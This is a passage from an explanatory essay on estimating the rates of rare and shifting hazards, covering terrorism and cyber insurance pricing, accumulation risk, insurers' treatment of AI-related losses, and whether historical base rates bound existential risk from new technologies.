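| Radioactive "dirty bomb" in the office district | 1% | 0.001 | $20 billion | $20 million |
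| Total | 100% | 0.100 | – | $35 million |

More than half of the expected loss comes from the dirty bomb, which the experts expect to be used once in a thousand years. The expected loss would be about $17 million if they had assigned it 0.1% of attacks, and about $75 million if they had assigned it 3%. A record of ten or even 200 years could not show which share is right. Ulrich likewise named the severity of attacks with such weapons, not the frequency of attacks, as the largest source of volatility in the RMS results. Excluding the dirty bomb would reduce the expected loss to $15 million and remove most of the disagreement.

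The rate of 0.10 matches the region's one disaster in ten years, but this only weakly confirms it. If the police foil 80% of attempts, the rate is 0.20, and if they foil 95%, it is 0.05. The probability of exactly one disaster in ten years is 27% at a rate of 0.20, 30% at 0.05 and 37% at 0.10. The experts' agreement in the second round is not strong evidence either, because people who read the same reports can make the same mistake.

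This insurance would be expensive even if the insurer estimated the expected loss correctly, because the insurer must hold capital against the bad years and will charge for doing so. With the dirty bomb excluded, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $97 million, or 6.5 times the expected loss. RMS reported a ratio of almost six for its own American model.

Insurers can also control terrorism risk without using a rate. Ulrich gave the example of a company that limits itself to $500 million of insured value within any 400-metre radius, or to a $100 million loss from a two-ton truck bomb anywhere in the country. Berkshire similarly insured part of the Sears Tower in Chicago after the attacks, but refused to cover many towers in one city unless the policies excluded nuclear explosions. These limits most directly address Buffett's complaint about exposure, because they work even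 if the estimated frequency is badly wrong.

### What foiled plots add

RMS counted 30 major plots in the United States that led to convictions in the decade after September 2001. It named three major plotters whom the authorities had failed to stop in the years before the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner in 2001, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried the same in 2009, and Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Their bombs failed, and all three men were convicted.

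If those three plots are among the 30, the authorities foiled 90%, and 0.3 plots a year got past them. Since none of the three bombs worked, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of working. The estimated rate of successful attacks is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 a year. This estimate is rough, but it uses events that a list of insured losses would leave out.

The 27 foiled plots do not affect this figure, because there would still have been three unfoiled plots in ten years if the authorities had foiled 270. Foiled plots do help estimate how the rate would shift if conditions changed. If 3 plots a year continue and the share foiled drops from 90% to 80%, the number getting through doubles. This result depends on what counts as a plot, and RMS described many of the plotters as amateurs with more enthusiasm than skill. If half of the foiled plots could never have led to an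 attack, the authorities stopped about 82% of the serious ones, and a fall of ten percentage points in that share would raise the number getting through by about half.

### When an attack lowers the later rate

In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005), Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the RMS model, argued that major terrorist attacks do not follow a Poisson process because governments respond to them. A government cannot stop a second hurricane, but after a major attack it can tighten borders, pass new laws and spend more on security. Another major attack then becomes less likely, whereas a major earthquake makes another more likely for a while. Woo therefore thought three or more major attacks at separate times in one year extremely unlikely.

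An attack can raise a forecaster's estimate of the rate of successful attacks while the government's response lowers the true rate. Suppose a forecaster believed the rate was 0.02 a year, and an attack reveals weaknesses that imply it was really 0.10. If the government's response prevents 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the new rate is 0.03. The forecaster should raise the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03, even though the true rate has fallen from 0.10. A model that only counts attacks would not account for this fall.

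Security can also move attacks from one target to another. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, the United States strengthened or relocated dozens of others. Terrorists later scouted the American consulate in Istanbul, but its security deterred them from planning an attack. In November 2003 they bombed the city's British consulate and HSBC offices instead. An insured building's risk therefore depends partly on how well neighbouring buildings are protected, and a fall in attacks on protected targets may overstate the fall in total attacks.

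The evidence for a strong suppressive effect is mixed. RMS credits the laws introduced after the London bombings of 7 July 2005 with curbing radicalisation in Britain. But its list of British plots that the authorities failed to stop includes an attack on London transport two weeks later, on 21 July, when the police were already on high alert. That attack failed because the bombs were faulty. France suffered three mass-casualty attacks between January 2015 and July 2016, which also suggests that a government's response can take a long time to work, if it works at all.

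Ulrich went further than Woo and said that the frequency of successful attacks was less uncertain than that of hurricane landfalls, since security services would never allow dozens of attacks in a year. This confuses variation in the yearly count with uncertainty about its average. Good policing may reduce the variation, but an insurer still has to estimate the average, and there is more than a century of data for hurricanes and very little for terrorism.

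### Did terrorism change after 2001?

Enders and Sandler (2005), in *After 9/11*, looked for breaks in the number of transnational attacks, which involve more than one country. They first treated September 2001 as a known break date, then estimated the break dates from the data. The overall number of incidents changed little. Hostage-takings, which are hard to organise, became a smaller share of all incidents, and simple bombings became a larger share of the incidents that killed people. With the second method, they found earlier breaks in the mid-1970s and the 1990s.

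The shift towards simple bombings fits Woo's view that terrorists choose the easiest route to a deadly attack. Because the total number of incidents held steady, insurers had little reason to conclude that terrorism of every kind had become more frequent. They needed to revise their estimates of how large an attack could be and how often one that large might happen. A count of all incidents is little help with either estimate, because it gives a minor bombing the same weight as the destruction of the World Trade Center. The study also had only a few years of data after the attacks, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

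Enders and Sandler found that reasonable forecasts were possible if the model incorporated breaks fairly quickly. This is harder in practice than in hindsight. Enders, Prodan and Liu point out in *Forecasting Transnational Terrorism and Other Series* that the data contain an unknown number of breaks of unknown form. They name the rise of religious fundamentalism, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of al-Qaeda as causes of change.

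### How likely the attack had been

Could insurers have estimated the risk of such an attack from the smaller ones before it? In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a worldwide database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data, and fitted curves to the death tolls of the rest. The next largest attack had killed about 500 people.

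A simplified version of their calculation shows how the rate of small attacks leads to an estimate for a very large one:

1. Of the attacks in the database, 994 killed at least ten people.
2. A power law, the kind of curve that also fits the sizes of wars, describes these attacks well, with an exponent of 2.4. The chance that one of them kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600.
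3. The expected number of attacks that large is 994/2,600, or 0.38.
4. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38), or about 32%.

The full method repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the data. It gives 30% or 35% with a power law, depending on the rule for setting the size at which the curve begins, and 19% and 11% with two other curves that fit about as well. Clauset and Woodard conclude that an attack of that size was not an outlier.

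An underwriter in August 2001 might not have found the same answer, because about 88% of the attacks in the database date from 1998 or later, and many happened during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Before 1998 the database recorded mainly international attacks, so part of the increase reflects a change in coverage. As a fairer test, Clauset and Woodard also ran the analysis on the attacks before 1998 alone. They estimated a 48% chance of at least one attack as large as that of September 2001, with a 90% interval of 31–61%. The earlier attacks were therefore informative, but using them meant extrapolating far beyond the largest loss so far.

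An American insurer would have needed a narrower estimate, since these figures cover the whole world and count deaths instead of insured losses. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimated probability depended heavily on the fitting method. It was 3% over 40 years when the fitting procedure set where the curve began, and 23% when Clauset and Woodard fitted only attacks that killed ten or more people. A premium based on the second figure would be about nine times as high as one based on the first.

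The method also assumes that attacks are independent and that the distribution of their sizes does not change. Paddock (2013), in an editorial in the journal that published the study, noted that discussants had questioned whether attacks are independent and identically distributed. Woo's argument is one reason to doubt that they are. Clauset and Woodard themselves thought the process was unlikely to stay constant over long periods, and warned that the frequency of large attacks might fall faster than that of small ones.

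They also forecast the chance of at least one terrorist attack as large as that of September 2001 between 2012 and 2021. It was 19–46% if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4–12% with 400 a year, and 64–94% with 10,000. No single terrorist attack in that decade killed as many people. The forecast chance of that outcome was 54–81% at 2,000 attacks a year, so it is no evidence against the method.

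### A quarter of a century without a comparable loss

No terrorist attack in the United States has caused a comparable insured loss since 2001. By the rule of three, 25 years without such a loss put a 95% upper limit of 0.12 a year on the average rate over that period. This is evidence against the most alarming expectations of 2002, when the American Academy of Actuaries reported that the federal government thought further extreme attacks likely. If such losses had occurred at an average rate of one every five years, the chance of 25 years without one would have been less than 1%.

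The quiet record is much less useful for choosing between models. If one model predicts such a loss every 50 years on average and another every 250, the chances of 25 quiet years are 61% and 90%, respectively. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should now assign the second model a probability of only 60%. For an attack expected once in a thousand years, such as the dirty bomb in the example, the chance of 25 quiet years is 98%, so observing them provides almost no information about the rate.

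Smaller events offer a better test, because the models also imply how many plots will get past the authorities and where attacks will occur. RMS reported that its modelled frequency closely matched the record for the decade after September 2001 once it allowed for near misses. That is encouraging, but RMS chose which near misses to count and was checking a product it sold. The Boston bombing took place outside the five urban areas to which RMS assigned about three-quarters of the expected loss. One attack outside those areas is not surprising, since the model assigned about a quarter of the expected loss to the rest of the country.

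The record also reflects the security measures of those years. If the government had foiled fewer plots, the same terrorists might have caused a large loss, so 25 quiet years do not show that the country could safely cut security spending. In 2013, critics of the federal backstop pointed out that insurers had collected premiums for more than ten years without incident and doubled their capital to about $600 billion. RMS replied that a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Chicago could cost $530 billion. The size of that loss is a sound argument for a backstop, but it doesn't help estimate how often the government should expect to pay.

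RMS also noted in 2013 that terrorism premiums had fallen steadily for ten years. The lack of losses justified little of that decline, though better security may have justified some. Suppose an insurer had started in 2001 with a prior equivalent to one such loss in 100 years. The gamma–Poisson update would lower the rate from 0.010 a year to 0.0089 after 12 quiet years, a cut of 11%, and to 0.0080 after 25, a cut of 20%. An insurer who cut the premium much further because no claims had arrived would again be pricing on experience and ignoring exposure.

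## Pricing a hazard that keeps changing: cyber insurance

Unlike terrorism insurers, who have almost no losses from which to estimate a rate, cyber insurers have plenty. But their hazard changes every few years, often because attackers adapt to defenders' latest measures. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, counted nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024 on about 4.4 million policies, or roughly 11 claims per 1,000 policies.

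A year of claims is enough to estimate that year's rate closely, but the rate may not last. If breaks arrive independently and once every three years on average, the chance that the rate has stayed the same for the past year is exp(−1/3), or 72%. The chance that it has stayed the same for the past five years is 19%. A cyber insurer can drop the old data and still have thousands of claims left. In the hypothetical region, where even the new cause produces only about one disaster a decade, the rate would change several times between disasters, and no weighting of the record could track the current rate.

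Adaptation also makes it harder to predict what a safeguard will do. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. According to *UK Cyber Claims 2025*, a report by the insurance broker Marsh, ransomware featured in 70% of Marsh clients' extortion claims in 2021 but only 24% in 2025. Better backups had made encryption less effective, so criminals increasingly stole data and threatened to publish it. An insurer that had responded to better backups by simply subtracting encryption claims from its forecast would have missed the data-theft extortion that replaced them.

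Fraud has changed in a similar way. An executive at the insurer Travelers told a conference that financial fraud and email impersonation made up about half of the company's cyber claims (Hemenway, 2026, *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*). Those claims became 57% more frequent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the frequency of other claims held steady, total frequency rose by about 22% in a year.

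### The ransomware surge of 2019–2021

From about 2019, ransomware gangs moved on to larger targets, rented their software to other criminals and began stealing files as well as encrypting them. Insurers track the effect on their business with the loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims. The credit-rating agency Fitch put the ratio for stand-alone American cyber policies at about 47% in 2019 and 73% in 2020. Insurers often spend about another 30% of premiums on running the business, so a ratio of 73% leaves them no profit on the policies.

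Prices rose much more than the loss ratio had. In the last quarter of 2021, Marsh's index of US cyber insurance prices was 130% higher than a year earlier. Part of that increase corrected years of underpricing, and part was a charge for uncertainty about how bad ransomware would get, so the increase doesn't imply that attacks had more than doubled.

The loss ratio fell to about 65% in 2021 and 43% in 2022, but it does not measure the hazard either, because it also depends on premiums. If the average premium doubled between those two years, claims cost per policy rose by about a third, from 65 to 86 for every 100 of the 2021 premium. The lower ratio attracted competitors, and worldwide prices then fell in every quarter from the third quarter of 2023 onwards.

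### Security requirements and one-year policies

Insurers raised their security requirements as well as their prices. By 2021 a company renewing its cover often had to show that it required a second proof of identity at login, kept backups that an intruder could not reach, and ran software to detect intruders. These requirements probably lowered the claim rate, but they also changed who had insurance. Companies with weak security lost their cover or paid much more for it, so claims could fall even if attacks on companies in general did not. A claim rate from 2019 therefore has a different reference class from today's rate, because it describes a different set of policyholders.

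Short policies limit the cost of a wrong estimate. Cyber cover usually runs for one year, for much the same reason that USGS forecast Oklahoma's induced earthquakes one year at a time. Suppose an insurer sells one-year policies evenly through the year, charges $100 for each and expects $50 in claims. If the claim rate suddenly doubles, existing policies will have six months left on average, and each will cost the insurer an average of $25 extra before it can be repriced. That would hurt the insurer but not ruin it. On a ten-year policy, the average extra cost would be $250 for each $100 of annual premium.

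An annual policy gives no protection against a single event that strikes most policyholders in the same week.

### Accumulation

Insurers call this danger accumulation. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 claim. It expects 100 claims a year, and if the claims are independent, the actual number will usually fall between 80 and 120.

Now suppose that half of each policyholder's risk comes from a software provider they all use. Each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that the provider fails and all 10,000 policyholders claim at once. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer will see only about 50 in most years and will owe $1 billion in a year when the provider fails. There is a 95% chance that a ten-year record contains no such failure, and an insurer that priced on such a record would charge about half of what it should. It would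 be confusing experience with exposure, the same mistake Buffett described for terrorism.

Claims data contain some smaller examples. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. British claims fell in 2024 as a whole, but claims in the third quarter, which included the CrowdStrike failure, were 14% higher than in the same quarter of 2023, according to Insurance Business' *Marsh reports drop in UK cyber claims, but activity remains elevated*.

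For larger failures, insurers use scenario models. The modeller picks a shared provider, counts the policyholders who depend on it and works out what their policies would pay. Suppose 6,000 of an insurer's 10,000 policyholders use a cloud provider and a quarter of them have cover for failures at outside companies. The policies start paying after a ten-hour waiting period, and each policyholder loses $5,000 an hour. An 18-hour outage would cost the insurer 1,500 × 8 × $5,000, or $60 million. A 38-hour outage would cost $210 million.

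Those durations come from a real outage of Microsoft 365, the office software service, on 12–14 November 2026. It caused severe disruption for about 18 hours and some disruption for about 38. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected the first estimates of insured losses.

| Estimate by | Worldwide insured loss |
|---|---|
| CyberCube, a modelling firm | Most likely below $100 million, at most $350 million |
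| Morningstar DBRS, a rating agency | $300 million to $500 million |
| Acrisure, a broker | $700 million |

Even the highest figure is about 4% of annual worldwide cyber premiums. CyberCube expected few claims because many policies do not cover accidental failures at outside providers, and because most businesses found ways to keep working. But the estimates differ by a factor of seven, even though the outage's date, length and cause were already known. A scenario model for an outage that has not happened also needs a frequency, so its expected loss must be even less certain.

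### Silent cover

An insurer can accumulate losses it does not know it covers when its policies neither name nor exclude them. This is called "silent" cover. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, made the problem obvious. The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers argued that a war exclusion applied, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument.

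*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses. Insurers effectively charge nothing for silent cover, where the policy doesn't say whether it covers a loss, just as they charged nothing for terrorism cover before September 2001. Claims staff may also record a cyber loss as a property, fraud or professional liability claim, in which case a forecaster who counts only claims on cyber policies will underestimate the rate.

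### 105 incidents against 48

By late 2026 insurers had to decide whether AI had caused another break. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of them to AI.

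The known-date test applies directly, with two periods of equal length. If the rate had not changed, each of the 153 incidents would have had an even chance of falling in October. The chance that 105 or more would do so is about 2 in a million. To estimate how large the increase was:

1. Divide the counts to get the rate ratio: 105/48 = 2.19.
2. Calculate the standard error of its logarithm: √(1/105 + 1/48) = 0.174.
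3. Multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives 0.341, and take the exponential, 1.41.
4. Divide and multiply the ratio by 1.41. The interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.1.

So if the incidents were independent and the two periods comparable, reports rose by at least half and perhaps tripled. Neither condition is safe.

The most serious threat to this result is that October's incidents may have shared causes. They came during what the cybersecurity industry called "Black October". *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. That date falls inside Marsh's October window. If one flaw let criminals into dozens of companies, those incidents are closer to one event than to dozens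 of independent ones.

Season could also matter. Marsh's British clients made most of their claims in the second half of the year in both 2024 and 2025, although the CrowdStrike failure explains some of the 2024 pattern. Only the May window contained an American public holiday. Marsh may have gained clients between May and October. News of a crisis can also prompt companies to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Marsh's *Europe Cyber Claims Report 2025* attributes part of a 22% one-year rise in German notices to companies notifying insurers as a precaution.

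The next table gives the result under some invented but plausible adjustments.

| Assumption | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents, comparable periods | 2.2 | 1.6–3.1 |
| Late October is normally 25% busier than late May | 1.8 | 1.2–2.5 |
| Marsh has 10% more clients | 2.0 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Clients report 20% more readily | 1.8 | 1.3–2.6 |
| All three of these adjustments | 1.3 | 0.9–1.9 |
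| Every cause strikes four clients | 2.2 | 1.1–4.3 |
| One flaw caused 40 of October's incidents, counted as one | 1.4 | 0.9–2.0 |

No single adjustment, whether for season, clients or reporting, could remove the increase. Marsh would have had to more than double its clients in five months for growth alone to explain it. But the adjustments multiply, so three modest ones in the same direction leave an increase that could be due to chance.

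The effect of choosing these weeks is harder to judge, because the published figures cover only these two periods, but it would matter much more if incidents came in clusters. Suppose Marsh had looked at 12 two-week periods and picked the lowest and the highest. Under a constant rate, the chance of finding a gap this large would still be well below 1 in 1,000 if the incidents were independent, but roughly 40% if every cause struck four clients.

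Other evidence makes a real increase likely. Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms, and many reported between 30% and 100% more breaches in October 2026 than in the same period of 2025 or the rest of 2026. Comparing October with the previous October removes most of the seasonal effect. Sano (2026) reports in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notices that month, and that claims at Sompo were 2.5 times their average for the year to September.

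These firms may all have been counting victims of the same few flaws, so their agreement confirms that October was bad but is weaker evidence about whether the increase will last. Evidence from earlier months is more useful here. The head of incident response at the consultancy Kroll said that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the one before (Hinton, 2026, *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*). If the order were random, nine monthly counts would rise every month only once in 362,880 times. The remark was informal and came from a company that sells help after attacks, and Kroll's own growth could produce the same pattern. Even so, the reported pattern fits a gradual rise better than a single freak month.

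Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. This is weaker evidence of a large rise in attacks than it seems, because even a moderate rise can make rejections soar. For example, a firm that can handle 50 cases a month rejects none when 45 arrive and 10 when 60 arrive.

### Choosing a rate for the next renewal

An insurer renewing policies in December 2026 has to set prices before it knows whether the surge will last. It can average over hypotheses, as the forecaster in the hypothetical region did. Suppose an underwriter gives a 30% chance that the surge mostly fades, leaving incidents 10% above the May level, a 50% chance that they stay 50% above it, and a 20% chance that October's ratio of 2.2 persists. The expected ratio is then 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 1.52.

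How much a 52% increase in incidents raises total costs depends on the kind of incident. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports ransomware figures from the broker Willis in which direct attacks on a policyholder's own systems accounted for 58% of notices and 95% of costs, while incidents that began at a vendor accounted for 42% of notices and 5% of costs. The average direct attack therefore cost about 14 times as much. At those averages, total costs would rise by about 6% if all the extra incidents came through vendors and by about 85% if all were direct attacks. For an underwriter, the most useful additional fact about Marsh's 105 incidents would be how many were direct.

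Severity and frequency can also move in opposite directions. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Europe cyber incidents fall, but severity keeps insurers cautious* that the insurer Resilience found ransomware claims dropped by 53% in the first half of 2025 while their average cost rose by 17%. Total ransomware costs therefore fell by about 45% (0.47 × 1.17 ≈ 0.55).

### Why prices fell while claims rose

Cyber insurance prices did not rise in the third quarter of 2026, as one might expect them to if AI had made cyber-attacks much more common. Worldwide they fell by 4%, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, and in America they were flat, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. Yet American insurers received more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than a year earlier, and Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, noted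 in September that loss ratios were rising.

The same thing had happened in 2024, when American-based insurers collected about 2% less in premiums than in 2023 on almost the same number of policies, while the number of claims rose by almost 40%. To keep the loss ratio constant, the average claim would have had to cost about 30% less. That is possible, since average ransom payments by the broker Aon's American clients fell by 77% that year, but the premium figures alone are not enough to establish it.

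An insurance premium covers more than expected claims. Suppose a $100 premium consists of $50 for claims, $30 for expenses and $20 for profit and the cost of capital. If the claim rate rises by 20%, expected claims become $60. If new competitors also force the $20 down to $5, the premium falls to $95 even though claims have risen. Marsh attributes the wider fall in commercial insurance prices to strong results, cheaper reinsurance and new entrants, none of which requires risk to have fallen. Buyers also got broader cover and lower deductibles, so the price of a given amount of protection fell by more than the reported figure.

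Premiums also lag behind the cost of claims, according to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which treats recent trends in claim frequency and severity as a leading indicator of prices. The third quarter ended before Black October began, so third-quarter prices are no evidence about that surge.

Falling prices are an equally poor reason to dismiss a warning. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold, and Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reported his statement alongside the falling prices. Claim counts are a better reason to doubt him. A tenfold rise in frequency would mean about 110 claims per 1,000 policies a year instead of 11, and no insurer has reported anything close to that. He could still be right about the potential for a very large loss, which neither prices nor routine claims measure well.

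### An amplifier or a new peril

Schnur told Reuters that AI amplifies risk in all areas but is "not a peril" itself. Marsh's account of the October incidents supports this. Attackers used AI to find unpatched software, exposed systems and weak identity controls faster, and these weaknesses all predate AI. If AI only multiplies existing rates, old claims remain useful for comparing policyholders even after the overall rate has changed.

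That comparison may not last, however. A small company that was not worth a skilled criminal's time becomes worth attacking when an AI tool carries out most of the attack. Its hazard rate could rise tenfold while a bank's rises by 50%.

Policyholders' own use of AI may create a new peril. Many companies now rely on products built on a few large AI models, so one faulty or compromised model could harm thousands of them at once. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration is the one clearly new problem for insurability. They regard many of the other threats as familiar ones in a new form. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, likewise warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause correlated losses.

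The two positions concern different questions. Criminals' use of AI multiplies the rates of existing causes of loss, while shared reliance on a model adds a new cause. October's counts are evidence only about the rates of existing causes, and a few years without a serious failure of a shared model are weak evidence about the new one.

Reliance on a common provider is not new, as the Microsoft outage illustrates, and insurers can adapt their existing scenarios for the simplest case, in which a model stops working. It is harder to adapt them for a model that keeps working but gives bad answers. Its errors could lead to claims under professional liability, employment and directors' policies at the same time, and a scenario that covers only cyber policies would miss most of those claims. Insurers should therefore estimate this peril separately, as they did terrorism, instead of assuming that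 a higher cyber claim rate accounts for it.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because policies that don't mention AI already cover much of it and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. The growth of cyber insurance shows that insurers can build a market without a long loss history. But they may still have mispriced accumulation, since a market can grow for decades before its worst year.

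### Covering AI losses, excluding them or leaving them unmentioned

Insurers disagree about how to treat these losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' filings with American regulators and published their findings in September 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarises the three positions they found:

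- Some insurers exclude AI losses. Verisk, which supplies the industry's standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI in January 2026. Berkley filed a much broader one that reaches a company's use of AI, its staff training and even its public statements about AI.
- Some cover them explicitly. Munich Re insures against models that perform badly or invent facts, and Coalition covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use faked voices or video.
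- Most do neither. Their policies leave open the possibility of a payout but make a dispute more likely.

RAND inferred the size of the last group by elimination, so it is less certain than the filed exclusions. Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company says more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent policies. The company sells explicit AI cover, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure, but the figure is consistent with RAND's reading.

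The loss history for AI would be a poor basis for any of these decisions. In the databases that RAND examined, 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models, while 84% of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or faked media. An insurer would prepare for copyright claims against developers if it priced from the lawsuits, or for deepfakes if it priced from the incidents, but neither record contains the failure of a widely shared model.

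Insurers are increasingly interested in AI exclusions, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. An exclusion frees the insurer from covering losses whose rate is uncertain, but a broad one creates problems when attackers use AI too. If a policy excluded every loss "arising from AI", an ordinary ransomware claim could depend on whether the criminals had used an AI tool to write their emails, which the victim usually cannot know. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh is a broker and makes money by arranging cover, but the objection is sound. Some insurers have chosen to cover AI-related losses instead, and the Geneva Association, an insurance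 research body, notes that cyber policies may now explicitly include AI-driven attacks.

Exclusions will also distort the data that future forecasters use. If insurers exclude 40% of AI losses, claims data will contain at most the other 60%, and an actuary who treats the data as complete will underestimate the rate by at least 40%. If the excluded share grows from year to year, insured AI losses could fall while total AI losses rise.

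## Whether old base rates bound the existential risk from new technologies

An insurer that underprices a new hazard can correct the rate at the next renewal, but nobody could correct an estimate of human extinction risk after an extinction. Forecasters have to decide in advance how much they can infer about new technologies from a historical record that contains no human extinction and mostly predates those technologies.

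### Two arguments about the old record

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes the case for starting from history in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*:

1. People have introduced many technologies that were new in their time.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade.
3. So the mere fact that a technology is new cannot justify a rate far above the historical one.

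The opposing argument starts from what the record covers:

1. A record limits the rates only of hazards that existed during the years it covers.
2. For almost all of the past 200,000 years, people had no nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI.
3. So humanity's long survival sets no useful limit on the risk from these technologies.

Both arguments can be right. Anyone who expects a much higher rate then needs a reason beyond the technology's novelty, because of the first argument, but survival so far is not a reason to expect a low rate, because of the second.

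Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) illustrate how far the existential risk from new technologies could exceed the natural rate. Ord estimated the risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and 1 in 6 in total, including 1 in 10 from AI. If these figures, which are Ord's own judgements, are right, human activity poses more than 1,600 times as much risk as nature.

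Steinhardt's second premise depends on how one assigns causes. European ships carried the diseases that killed most of the people who died in the colonisation of the Americas, and industrial weapons caused much of the death toll of the World Wars. Steinhardt's data classify these events as epidemics and wars, but technology's record is much worse if it counts as a contributing cause.

Steinhardt next looked for technologies that share properties with past causes of catastrophe, such as self-replication and coordination. AI can copy itself, adapt to new data and perhaps coordinate in very large groups, so Steinhardt did not use the argument to dismiss it. The historical rate implied a 5% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity within 25 years, and Steinhardt expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. At a constant rate, a 15% chance over 25 years is 0.0065 a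 year, more than three times the historical rate of 0.002.

The base rate for catastrophes cannot be extrapolated directly to extinction. In Steinhardt's data, events that kill ten times as large a share of humanity are about ten times as rare. Another tenfold step, from 10% of humanity to everyone, would give an extinction rate of 0.0002 a year. That is 17 times the annual upper bound of 1 in 87,000 derived from humanity's survival so far. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−40), or practically zero. The pattern must therefore break down somewhere between the loss of 10% of humanity and extinction, but the historical data do not show where.

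Extinctions of other species show that a long record of survival can be a poor guide to the risk from a new hazard. A typical species has about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, so about 4% should disappear in 40,000 years. But between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of the larger mammal species died out. Steinhardt, following a review, attributes this mainly to human hunting and disturbance, with climate change contributing. Many of those species had survived for a very long time before they first encountered human hunters.

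Some people have used the natural rate to judge what is safe as well as to forecast risk. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) criticises scientists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, for arguing that an experiment is safe enough if its risk is at worst comparable to natural extinction risks. The natural risk is unavoidable, and any new risk adds to it. Ten experiments that each matched the natural rate would raise the total risk to eleven times that rate.

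### Counting inventions instead of years

If the danger comes from inventions, years may be the wrong thing to count. Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are fairly harmless inventions and a black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far.

After n harmless draws, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next ball is black. After 100 harmless inventions, that is 1/102, or about 1%. The chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is

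m/(n + m + 1).

For another 100 inventions, this is 100/201, or about 50%. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones, so the definition of a draw matters a great deal.

| One draw is | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of at least one black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1775 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
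| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 91% |

The last row, which assumes 2% annual growth, is not cause for alarm, because much economic output, such as bread, does not lead to discoveries. Steinhardt considered a similar approach, measuring time in doublings of the world economy. The economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so if this were the right measure, catastrophes should now be far more frequent per decade. Steinhardt saw no sign of that in the data, but did not test it formally.

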